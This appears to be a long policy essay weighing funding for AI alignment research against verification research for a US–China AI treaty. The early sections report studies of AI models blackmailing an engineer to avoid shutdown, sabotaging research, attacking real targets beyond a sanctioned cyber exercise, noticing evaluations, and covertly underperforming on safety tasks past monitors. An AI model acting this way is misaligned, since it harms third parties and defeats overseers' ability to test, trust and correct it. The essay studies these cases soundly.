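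The most detailed recent experiments come from Anthropic. It had found that its Claude 4 models, and other companies' models, sometimes did seriously unethical things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behavior out of two older models. Their main tests checked whether a model would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when tempted to.

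They first generated about 10,000 examples of the assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then kept the same sort of situations but rewrote the answers so that the assistant both did the right thing and explained its ethical reasons. This reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples, about 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), reduced it to about 1%.

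Training on a quite different set of examples cut the misbehaviour just as much, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. The assistant itself was never tempted to misbehave and had no tools to do so. The training also improved the model's results on a broader audit of its behaviour, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to pass one test.

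In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents persisted through further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and might have undone the benefit.

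This is good evidence that predictable safety work can achieve something. The researchers identified a failure, tested explanations for it, and put the remedy into products. But the results were easier to measure than to predict. Kutasov and colleagues repeatedly describe their findings as surprising. When they left out the final step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

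The experiments also showed that a good score can mislead. Training on situations close to the tests improved the test results but not the results of the separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in that way, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A funder who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues warn that they worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, that their tests cover a limited number of scenarios, and that aligning superintelligent AI "is still an unsolved problem".

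Seven months later, Lindsey was less encouraging about the field. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues selected the methods that generalised best from many they tried, whereas Lindsey was describing what usually happens. Lindsey's account is therefore more useful to a funder assessing an untested proposal.

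An accident in July 2026 provided a harder test than any Anthropic had designed. UK AISI was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

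To learn why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the exercise in simulation for UK AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model's reasoning often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers got similar results with other companies' models. Anthropic had probably trained Mythos 5 with the methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe, or with improved versions of them. If so, the model had learned from that training to give the right answer about harm, but had not reliably learned to act on that answer in a long technical task.

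### Tests that models recognise

Quick feedback is useful only if it is accurate, and models increasingly notice when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If such a model behaves well in a test, the tester cannot be sure that it would do the same in ordinary use.

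The model may consider the possibility that it is being tested and then behave as it would have anyway, so the figure does not mean that it was pretending 96% of the time. Anthropic's own audits provide a narrower measure, which cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The auditors used interpretability tools to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's substantive choices. They found that it had in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

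A model's suspicion that it is being tested could make its score too good or too bad. It might behave better than usual in order to pass. In the UK AISI incident, though, the attacks occurred alongside a belief that the targets were simulated, and a model that thought they were real might have held back. Until researchers know which way the scores are off, a measured improvement in behaviour is weaker evidence than it was when models seldom considered whether they were being tested.

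Even so, the field learned about these problems quickly. UK AISI reported the July incident on August 4, and both it and Anthropic published investigations on October 23. Learning within three months that a method does not carry over is the kind of feedback that advocates of predictable work have in mind, but it is not the same as being able to predict that the method will succeed.

Interpretability has been even harder to forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers found a way in 2023 to map combinations of artificial neurons to concepts in a very small model, which raised hopes and attracted tens of millions of dollars. It reports that by 2024 and 2025, teams mapping the same model were getting different maps, and attempts to use the maps, for instance to detect lies, generally did no better than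 simpler methods.

The mood changed again in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most neurons in large language models have a single main function after all. He put the share at roughly 90% in preliminary checks of one model. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz reports that some OpenAI employees greeted this as a historic discovery, while many interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. He considers it important but thinks it leaves alignment far from solved. A funder in 2023 would have expected too much of the next two years, but giving up in 2025 would have meant missing this result.

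Whole safety plans can also be long shots. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates Google's plan of April 2025 as the best from a leading AI company and lists eight conditions that must all hold for it to work. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the plan would have a 43% chance of working. Some of the conditions can be met in more than one way, which improves the odds. Still, a project with rapid and measurable progress may be part of a plan that is about as likely to fail as to succeed.

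### Whether companies would pay for it anyway

AI companies already pay for much safety research themselves. Anthropic funded Lindsey's team and the blackmail experiments. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. A philanthropist who pays for one more alignment researcher may only be adding to a team that the company would have enlarged anyway.

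This objection is strongest against work that improves the product. In the formula, r includes only results that nobody else would have found in time. If a grant has a 40% chance of producing a useful training method, but companies would have found the same method in three cases out of four, r is 10%. In those three cases, the grant still has value if it produces the method sooner. Getting a method three months earlier matters little in a ten-year slowdown but a great deal under Plan C, where three months may be half the time available.

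Funders can avoid much of the problem by choosing work that companies have little reason to do. Independent testing is the clearest example, because companies have mixed incentives to find and publish their own failures. A government institute's test exposed the behaviour of Mythos 5, and an outsider could carry out the measurements that cheema wants. The head of CeSIA suggests another gap, a shared software library for a technique that screens conversations for attempts at misuse. The technique has been public for more than a year, but nobody has built a library that smaller companies could install, so each company's few safety engineers have to build it again. Such a library would involve little scientific risk, and no single company has much reason to pay for it.

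### Whether it speeds up AI, and whether AI will soon do it

Some safety research makes AI more capable or easier to sell. Training models on people's ratings of their answers was partly an alignment project, and it helped turn erratic text generators into chatbots with more than a billion users. If better alignment makes companies willing to hand more work to AI, or to release models sooner, it could leave less time for other safety research.

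Defenders often reply that companies would have made the profitable discoveries anyway, so a grant does little to speed up AI. That is fair, but it implies that the grant also does little good. The reply works better for research with no commercial use, such as investigating why a model misbehaved in an accident. A funder worried about speeding up AI should therefore prefer the same projects as a funder worried about duplicating what companies do. Safety work may also sometimes slow companies down. For example, the staff Anthropic reassigned came mainly from the teams that build and run its models.

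Automation may affect when funders should pay for safety research. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that AI already makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps as much as three times. If safety research speeds up by a similar amount, and the effect grows, money spent in 2028 will buy far more safety research than money spent now. A funder might then save the money, or spend it today on something that AI cannot speed up, such as building trust between officials.

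But someone has to judge whether the AI's safety research is any good, and there is already reason to doubt that it is. OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model closely matched programming tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and about 16% on the others. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and that the model may find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly. The researchers' automated monitors did not flag most of the cases as misalignment.

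Automation therefore makes some human work more urgent. Plans C and D both end with people handing safety research to AI systems, and the outcome depends on whether those people can tell sound research from bad. They need to develop methods for checking before the handover. Ordinary improvements to training can more easily wait until AI can do more of the work.

### Whether a few months would be enough

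How much all this is worth depends on how hard alignment is. Some researchers now think it is fairly easy. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, published in March 2026, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects developers to have many chances to learn from failure, since no new model will be far enough ahead of the others to seize control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. If they are right, neither an extra alignment grant nor a treaty would reduce the risk by much. Both made these judgements before the incidents of summer 2026.

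People who want a treaty usually believe the reverse, and they answer Greenblatt that safety research cannot succeed in the time that Plans C and D allow. The history of the blackmail problem supports them. Anthropic released the Claude 4 models that had it in May 2025 and Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the same tests, in November. It took six months to fix one failure that researchers knew about, could reproduce at will, and could study in a model too weak to do much damage. Plan C allows two to nine months to fix every failure that matters, including ones nobody has noticed, in systems that may be able to hide them. Anthropic's recent six-week delay was shorter than the low end of that range, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

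Advocates of predictable work can answer that researchers have more time than the final months, since they are already working and AI will speed them up. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, expects safeguards to improve step by step along with the models. But work done in advance helps only if it carries over to much more capable systems, and according to Lindsey, alignment training often fails to carry over even when the same model faces new situations. Faster AI research also makes each step bigger and leaves less time to learn from one model before the next arrives.

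If that is right, d_D is tiny, and Plan D's high probability matters little. Suppose Plan D has a 50% chance, and a grant lowers the risk of takeover under it by a tenth of a percentage point. A verification grant of the same size would do as much good by making Plan A one or two tenths of a point more likely and Plan D correspondingly less likely. Greenblatt expects a few months' delay by the leading company to lower the risk a great deal, so he has good reason to prepare for one. Larsen and Kokotajlo think a takeover would still be likely after such a delay. On their view, a funder who backs work for the most likely plan is paying for research that won't be finished in time.

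## The case for funding only what could be used soon or without a treaty

A funder can support some verification work without supporting all of it. Officials could use some of this work within days of a president deciding to seek a deal, while other parts would take years to build and be useless without a treaty. There are two arguments for funding only part of it. The first is that much of the work will be far easier once a crisis has begun. The second is that funders should favour tools that are worth having whatever governments decide.

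### A deal made in weeks

The 2026 essay *The Scramble* imagines an American president who becomes frightened of superintelligence and summons the heads of the AI companies to the White House. Its author expects the following weeks to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days and in which President Kennedy made the main decisions with about fifteen advisers. Treaties usually take much longer. Governments spent three years negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and two more putting it into effect.

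In the essay's timetable, officials have two to four weeks to reach an interim deal. The deal would gain about three months by placing strict rules on the largest data centres, so that nobody trains an AI that could take over AI research. Supporters call this pacing because companies would keep developing AI, but at a deliberately limited speed. American companies would sign a charter and check one another's compliance. To check China's compliance, Washington would rely on spies, satellites and inspectors, which it already trusts. Meanwhile, both governments would work on a more durable agreement.

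The United States could begin a pause before China agreed to one. The author guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where American companies stopped, so a three-month pause would use up only part of the American lead.

The comparison with Cuba is imperfect because, as mikko points out in *mikko's shortform*, it is much harder to show that AI development has stopped than that missiles have left an island. An interim deal would therefore leave more room for cheating than Kennedy's did, and both sides would have to accept that for a few months.

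The author would not be surprised if a crisis multiplied the number of people working on verification by 100 to 1,000, and the essay's advice to funders depends on that possibility. The author would leave elaborate chip hardware, cryptographic proofs of how a company trained a model, and systems for mutual verification to the people who join later. Funders are advised to pay first for inspection procedures, counts of chips as they pass through the supply chain, and satellite and heat monitoring. The author also wants them to pay people to think about the bargaining: what each side would do without a deal, what the US government could offer, and how the deal would end.

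Some of this work is cheap. One proposal is to draft the memo the president would need at the first meeting and list what existing intelligence methods can and cannot detect. RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises in which participants play the president's senior security advisers during an AI crisis and recommend a response. Prizes might attract specialists in arms control and intelligence who have never worked on AI.

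### The exchange rate on early work

The author says the "exchange rate" on doing elaborate work early is poor. Suppose the field has 100 people today and would have 10,000 from the first day of the interim deal. Today's field does 100 person-years of work in a year, while the larger field would do 2,500 in the deal's three months. A year of early work on an elaborate device would therefore add only 4% to the work governments had when the deal ran out.

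Inspection procedures are a much better use of funds, because officials need them before the new staff arrive. A field of 100 people can do about 8 person-years of work in a four-week scramble. If those people spent the year before it on inspection procedures, officials would start with about 13 times that much work already done.

The 4% figure assumes that output grows in proportion to staff, which it rarely does. Ten thousand people cannot all work on one circuit board, and many of the people best suited to the problem may already be in the field. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that the pace of safety research rises with spending to the power of 0.3. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) On that assumption, 100 times the spending would make research only about four times as fast (100^0.3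 ≈ 4).

The table gives the time that an enlarged field would need to repeat a year of today's work.

| How pace grows with resources | 100 times the resources | 1,000 times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 4 days | 9 hours |
| To the power of 0.6 | 23 days | 6 days |
| To the power of 0.3 | 3 months | 6 to 7 weeks |
| To the power of 0.1 | 7 to 8 months | 6 months |

If the power is 0.3 and the field grows a hundredfold, the larger field would need the entire interim deal to do what today's field does in a year. A year of early work on elaborate devices would then double what governments had at the end of the deal. Even if the power is 0.6, that early year would add about a quarter.

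These powers are rough. Cook, who supplied the model's estimates, says he thought about some of them for no more than five minutes, and his 90% range for this one is 0.1 to 0.6. The estimate is also for AI safety research, and building monitoring devices may be easier or harder to divide among many people. The essay's order of priorities still holds, because a year of early work does far more for the scramble than for the months after it. But the case for leaving elaborate tools alone is much weaker than it would seem from the growth in staff.

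### What later money cannot hurry

Some engineering takes a fixed amount of time, however many people governments hire. For example, one team builds a tamper-resistant case, another breaks into it, and the first designs a better one. If each round takes two months and the device needs six rounds before anyone should trust it, the work takes a year. A programme that began with the three-month interim deal would be halfway through its second round when the deal expired. If a foundation had already paid for five rounds, the programme could finish the sixth with a month to spare.

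Cook and Corlouer's model somewhat supports this reply. When they assumed that each piece of research depends heavily on earlier pieces, the best plan was to spend faster now. But they had not expected this result, and they got a similar one when they assumed that researchers could easily divide up the work, so it is only weak evidence for the reply.

Trust between people is also slow to build. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that funders would lose something by putting off all long-term work. It says that detailed plans using existing techniques are most valuable if AGI comes soon, while building an AI safety community in China is more valuable if AGI comes later, partly because building one will probably take a long time. A funder who followed *The Scramble* strictly might neglect the unofficial dialogues through which an American negotiator would learn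 whom to call in Beijing.

Relying on a large increase in government funding is also risky. The author expects the increase because a government that had made an interim deal would already be alarmed enough to spend heavily. But a milder scare might lead to talks without that spending, and negotiators would then have only what earlier funders had paid for.

### A model of when to spend

The same choice between acting now and waiting applies to a funder's whole budget. Cook and Corlouer imagined a single funder controlling all the money set aside for reducing risk from AI, which they estimated at about $4 billion in October 2022. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over how AI develops, and invests the rest. Research slowly goes out of date, while influence fades faster and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

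The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × f(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here f(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. Q rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence build up, so spending achieves the most in the middle of the curve. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. The full model has about 40 inputs users can change.

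Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, compared with an actual rate of at most 3%. The highest rates applied if AGI was likely by about 2030 and hard to make safe. With a median arrival date of 2040 and medium difficulty in making AGI safe, the best rate for the 2020s was about 12%.

They also tested a case in which funders get a clear warning shortly before AGI arrives, similar to the crisis in *The Scramble*. The best plan was to spend more before the warning as well, rather than save money for it. The S-shaped curve probably explains this, since earlier preparation becomes more valuable if a late burst of spending can lift the funder onto the steep part.

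*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses another model and finds much lower rates, with the best never above 5% a year even if AGI is expected soon. It acknowledges that the model is wrong, though it may still be useful. The disagreement suggests that such models are better for identifying which assumptions matter than for setting a budget.

In 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated the effective altruism movement's wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt weeks later. Spending has still risen greatly. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety this year, a quarter of the endowment in the model. It also says that it has shortened its investigations and that most of its grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. Spending has largely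 sped up as advised, although the new fortunes make it hard to say what share of the available capital is being spent.

Forecasts have also moved towards the model's shortest timelines. In 2022 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a prediction site, was 2040. Under the model, a funder who now expects AGI around 2030 should spend 25% to 35% a year.

The model is less helpful on what to buy. It assumes that spending cannot delay AGI, but delay is the main purpose of a verified slowdown. Cook and Corlouer expected that allowing for delay would shift money from research to influence. They considered the model's poor handling of other people's research its biggest weakness, and noted that if outsiders do a great deal of research, the timing of the funder's own spending hardly matters. *The Scramble* makes that argument about elaborate verification tools, which it expects governments to fund.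 But the argument gives a funder no reason to save for the crisis, because governments would be paying by then. The better response is to spend now on work that would be finished too late if it waited for government money.

### Tests for low-regret policy

*The Scramble* allows one exception to its rule that new technology can wait. If security agencies already used and understood a tool, officials could rely on it from the first day. Agencies are unlikely to adopt a tool that has no use before a treaty, so the argument from timing also favors tools that are useful without one.

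The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made that argument in response to the July petition by AI company employees. It was unsure how much AI would speed up AI research or how dangerous that would be. It therefore looked for policies that a government would not regret if the danger turned out to be small. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, give five tests. A policy should

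- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage; and
- avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

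Verification does well on the second and fourth tests. Better verification tools would let governments restrict dangerous research without shutting down whole data centres. They would also let a cautious company slow down without taking its rivals' word that they had done the same. The last test is harder to pass. The institute recommends a government registry of AI chips, which would help inspectors but also give officials a list of who owns a very valuable resource.

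A device useful only under a treaty could pass the third test just by being cheap, since a few million dollars is trivial for the US government. But a foundation with a fixed budget could spend the same money on alignment research, so low cost is not enough to justify funding the device. The test also covers a policy's value if the danger proves small, whereas a foundation worried about Greenblatt's Plan D needs to know the device's value if the danger is great and governments still refuse to cooperate.

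Most of the institute's verification proposals are for building and testing tools. A consortium led by industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set goals, make grants and give researchers access to chips, since a single rack of the newest servers can cost over $3 million. The consortium would also coordinate construction of a data centre whose owners could prove what it was doing. The government's research agencies would fund prototypes and basic science, and its intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres abroad.

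The most unusual proposal is a contest in which each team would get a small cluster of chips and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest could show within months which devices fail against a determined opponent.

The institute wants the US government to use the AI dialogue with China that began in September 2026 to discuss which verification tools each side would accept, and whether the two governments or a third party should do the auditing. It also wants other countries' national AI institutes to help develop the methods. American and Chinese companies use data centres in other countries, and a deal that covered only American and Chinese territory would miss them.

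These proposals go further than *The Scramble*, which would leave a fully verifiable data centre until after the crisis had begun. The two nearly agree on prizes, though the institute would also offer them for faster cryptographic proofs. Since a prize for a clearly defined result costs little unless someone wins it, a funder could offer one for an elaborate tool without taking many people away from urgent work.

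### What the tools would do without a treaty

Checks on chip exports are the best example of a tool that would be useful today. The United States forbids the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get some of them through. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks that the government, exporters or private auditors could introduce within about a year. Some show where chips are, and others show who has them or what customers use them for.

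| Check | Effectiveness | A way to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting the data centre | High | Display dummy servers with copied serial numbers |
| Demanding that the owner send in randomly chosen chips within 24–48 hours | High | Send replicas or swap serial numbers |
| Timing a chip's replies to servers in known places | High | Reroute the signals or take over a server |
| Inspecting by remote video | Medium | Substitute video made by AI |
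| Auditing how much computing power a cloud company sells to each customer | Medium | Split the work among several companies |

Avellar and Grunewald based their ratings on judgement and did not test the checks. Even a visit can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly used fake servers, and one allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want to combine several checks, for example timing replies continuously and sending an inspector when something looks wrong.

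Locating chips by timing their replies to servers is also cheap. The chip software is estimated to cost under $1 million to develop, and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running to reply.

Several of these checks would carry over to a treaty. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were, and a treaty that capped training runs would need the same sum that auditors use for cloud companies:

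computing used = peak speed × share of peak used × time × number of chips

For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second would do about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at 40% of peak speed. If the treaty limit were lower than that, the auditors would have found a possible violation. They would still have to find out whether the customer had trained a new model or only run an existing one. Export checks also leave out chips in American data centres and chips that China makes for itself, and a treaty would have to cover both.

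Securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would also be useful without a treaty. The Institute for Progress says that well-resourced states can steal them today, and that a theft could erase an American lead overnight. It cites a RAND estimate that a small data centre secure enough to resist such attacks would cost $37–50 million, and a larger one $277–345 million. Researchers could also use such a data centre to test dangerous models that might otherwise escape, as OpenAI's did in July. Under a treaty, the same security would stop a government that had agreed to slow down from catching up by theft.

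Domestic audits do not depend on China either. American companies could use verification to hold one another to safety measures that none wants to adopt alone. They might agree not to train models on research into making viruses more dangerous, and then prove they had complied without revealing the rest of their data. If only American companies were involved, the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce the agreement without new technology.

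A use of this kind adds a term to the value of a verification grant:

value = S + p × (q₁ − q₀) × H

S is the good that the tool does without a treaty, and p is still the chance of a political window. Suppose a device designed only for a treaty would do 80 units of good if a window opened. An export-control device would do 40 units in a window, plus 5 units whether or not one opened, so its S is 5. If p is 10%, the expected value is 8 units for the treaty device and 9 for the export-control device. The treaty device is better if p is above 12.5%.

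S includes only good that would not have happened without the grant, so it can be very small. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is already developing location checks, which cost little compared with its profits. If a foundation's contribution to the export device were worth 1 unit instead of 5, the treaty device would be better whenever p exceeded 2.5%. A foundation would probably add more by paying independent engineers to try to defeat Nvidia's checks, or by developing standards for private auditors.

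### Whether Beijing would accept them

The same export-control work could make China less willing to accept a treaty's checks. The institute wants Washington to tighten the controls to increase America's advantage in computing power from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. It also wants American spies to collect more information from Chinese AI companies. If Chinese officials were asked to allow American location checks in their country's data centres, they might reasonably suspect that the checks would help Washington enforce its controls or choose targets for sabotage.

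If that suspicion made China refuse an agreement it would otherwise have signed, q₁ would fall below q₀, and the tool would do harm in the window its designers had hoped for. In the example above, if the export device lowered the value of a window by 60 units instead of raising it by 40, the expected loss at a p of 10% would be 6 units, more than the 5 units of good it did without a treaty.

Export controls could also reduce the number of chips the tools cover. The fewer American chips China can buy, the more it has to rely on its own, which will not run Nvidia's software. The institute's answer is to restrict the machines China needs to make chips, which would leave fewer chips to monitor. That might make a treaty easier to check, but it would give Beijing another grievance to raise in the talks.

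Rivals can still verify each other's conduct. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with arms agreements while competing in almost everything else. Through Project Vela, the Pentagon's research agency developed ways to detect nuclear tests that the Soviet Union might try to hide. The satellite monitoring and chip counts favoured in *The Scramble* work from outside a country, so they do not need its consent. The more precise checks that would let ordinary business continue rely on devices inside data centres, which do require consent.

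China might accept the same technique in a device that its own engineers had built or taken apart. Chinese officials would have reason to distrust a location check that had caught smugglers supplying China, so a foundation could publish its designs, invite Chinese teams to try to break them, and keep the project separate from export enforcement. But this separation would give up part of the advantage of early use, because catching smugglers is what would lead American officials to trust the check.

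## The case that cooperation with China fails on interests or does harm

A Chinese official might want an agreement, and even want it verified, but distrust an American location check because of what else the Americans would learn from it. Similar worries have stopped many arms control deals that would have left both sides better off. Some sceptics of cooperation research go further and argue that the US and China want incompatible things, which no verification device can change. Others think the research itself could raise the risk.

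### The trade-off between transparency and security

Both sides in an arms race pay for weapons that largely cancel out, yet agreements to limit them are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is partly because inspections can make a state easier to attack. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat, incomplete because a state that means to comply can prove it by letting inspectors in. But a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

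In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. Let τ be the probability that the monitoring state detects cheating in a given period. Two limits apply:

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

If inspections reveal less than τ_min, a state gains by cheating. If they reveal more than τ_max, the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. When τ_min is higher than τ_max, no level of inspection can sustain an agreement, and the two sides arm even though both would gain from one. This is more likely when cheating would be quick and decisive, which raises τ_min, or when the inspected sites hold other secrets, which lowers τ_max. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three sets of arms negotiations, covering rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

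In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, applies the theory to AI. He imagines a treaty that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size. To check compliance, a monitor might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could also reveal which sites do military work, how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, and how a leading company organises its research.

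Better technology does not necessarily reduce the risk of espionage. An AI system that is good at spotting a forbidden training run in a state's records is also good at inferring other things from them, and a rival could store the records and analyse them years later with a better system. Daley expects a loop in which one state fears espionage and hands over less data, the other becomes less sure of compliance and demands more access, and the demand increases the first state's fear.

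Yet this theory supports verification research more than it undermines it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides always reach a deal if monitoring reveals nothing except whether a state is complying. American negotiators came close to this in the 1980s with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a Soviet factory without exposing the details of permitted ones. Daley wants AI monitoring to have a similar property, which he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected state could confirm for itself what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks, though nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government. Research of this kind raises τ_max, so the trade-off is a problem that engineers might solve.

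The optimistic conclusion of Coe and Vaynman's model depends on treating an arms race as a loss to the two sides combined, so that there is always something to gain by avoiding it. This assumption may not hold for AI, because AI development also produces medicines, profits and economic growth. A government that expects to gain a lasting advantage may see no benefit in a deal, however discreet the inspectors are.

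### A leader who expects to win

Daley concedes that if a large enough lead in AI gives a permanent advantage, the leader "would not be incentivized" to take part in monitoring, since early warning would mostly help the country behind. He assumes in his proposal that both governments want warning and does not try to show that they do.

A model by the economist Li Gan helps to identify when a leader would refuse. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives each country 1 unit of value for surviving and 4 more for full control over how AI is used. A catastrophe destroys both. With an agreement, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the cost of pausing is 0.2; in a race, the chance is 40% and the cost of development is 0.8. If each country has half the control, the payoffs before paying for monitoring are

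agreement: (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5

race: (1 − 0.4) × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.8 = 1.0

Gan assumes that an agreement would leave each side with the share of control it would have had in a race, which a sceptic in Washington would deny. Suppose the United States expects 90% of the control if it races and half if it signs. Racing is then worth (1 − 0.4) × (1 + 0.9 × 4) − 0.8 = 1.96, still less than the 2.5 from an agreement. Even with this confidence in winning, the United States would prefer to race only if it put the chance of catastrophe in a race below about 28%.

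The numbers are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. But the example shows why the leader's incentive to sign depends partly on how hard alignment is. An American president who agreed with Larsen and Kokotajlo about the danger of a race would have reason to sign even with a commanding lead, while one who shared Garriga-Alonso's view that alignment is fairly easy would not.

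The American lead may also be too short to rely on. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts it at about seven months, and AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that export controls only delay China from catching up. However, seven months could be decisive if AI took over AI research in that time. The possibility of such an intelligence explosion is the main reason for wanting a treaty, but it is also the best reason for the leading country to think it can win without one. Anthropic, in an essay on how the rivalry might stand in 2028, argues that democracies must stay ahead and should not squander the American lead in computing power.

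Verification can do more to keep a deal going than to start one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if monitors notice a violation almost immediately, the violator has little time to build a lead and so gains less by cheating. That reassures a government that already prefers a deal to a race.

Cheaper monitoring could also make a deal last longer. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so a country that broke the agreement would catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. Its rival would have less time to respond and would need more monitoring to deter it. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. The countries would never sign if monitoring cost twice as much. If it cost half as much, the agreement would stay worthwhile for about 32 months, still far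 short of Plan A's five-year pause. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets it exposes, so the real limits are probably tighter.

### What each government would refuse

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, newsletter writer Dave Friedman thinks Plan A avoids the hard part of the bargaining. The plan gives China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier. These terms might win over Beijing, but they are the ones Washington would be most likely to reject. If negotiators removed them and preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see the treaty as a way to contain China. Inspectors can confirm that both sides are keeping their promises, but they can't make the division of benefits acceptable.

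Friedman also doubts that Chinese leaders will change their minds once they understand superintelligence. They might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an international system that exposes their research and limits their military. He cites the plan's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

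*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept a check that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chatham House concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both "at present", but expects that a crisis could change both governments' calculations. The paper came out in March, before the summer's accidents and the opening of an official AI dialogue in September.

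The Chinese objection to sharing weights is a serious problem for Plan A, which depends on research transparency, but it does not rule out every kind of verification. Inspectors would not need to see the weights to count chips or confirm the total computing power used in a training run. Friedman himself calls verification research a sensible investment. He would begin with narrower arrangements, such as crisis hotlines, notice of certain activities and limited visits to declared civilian data centres.

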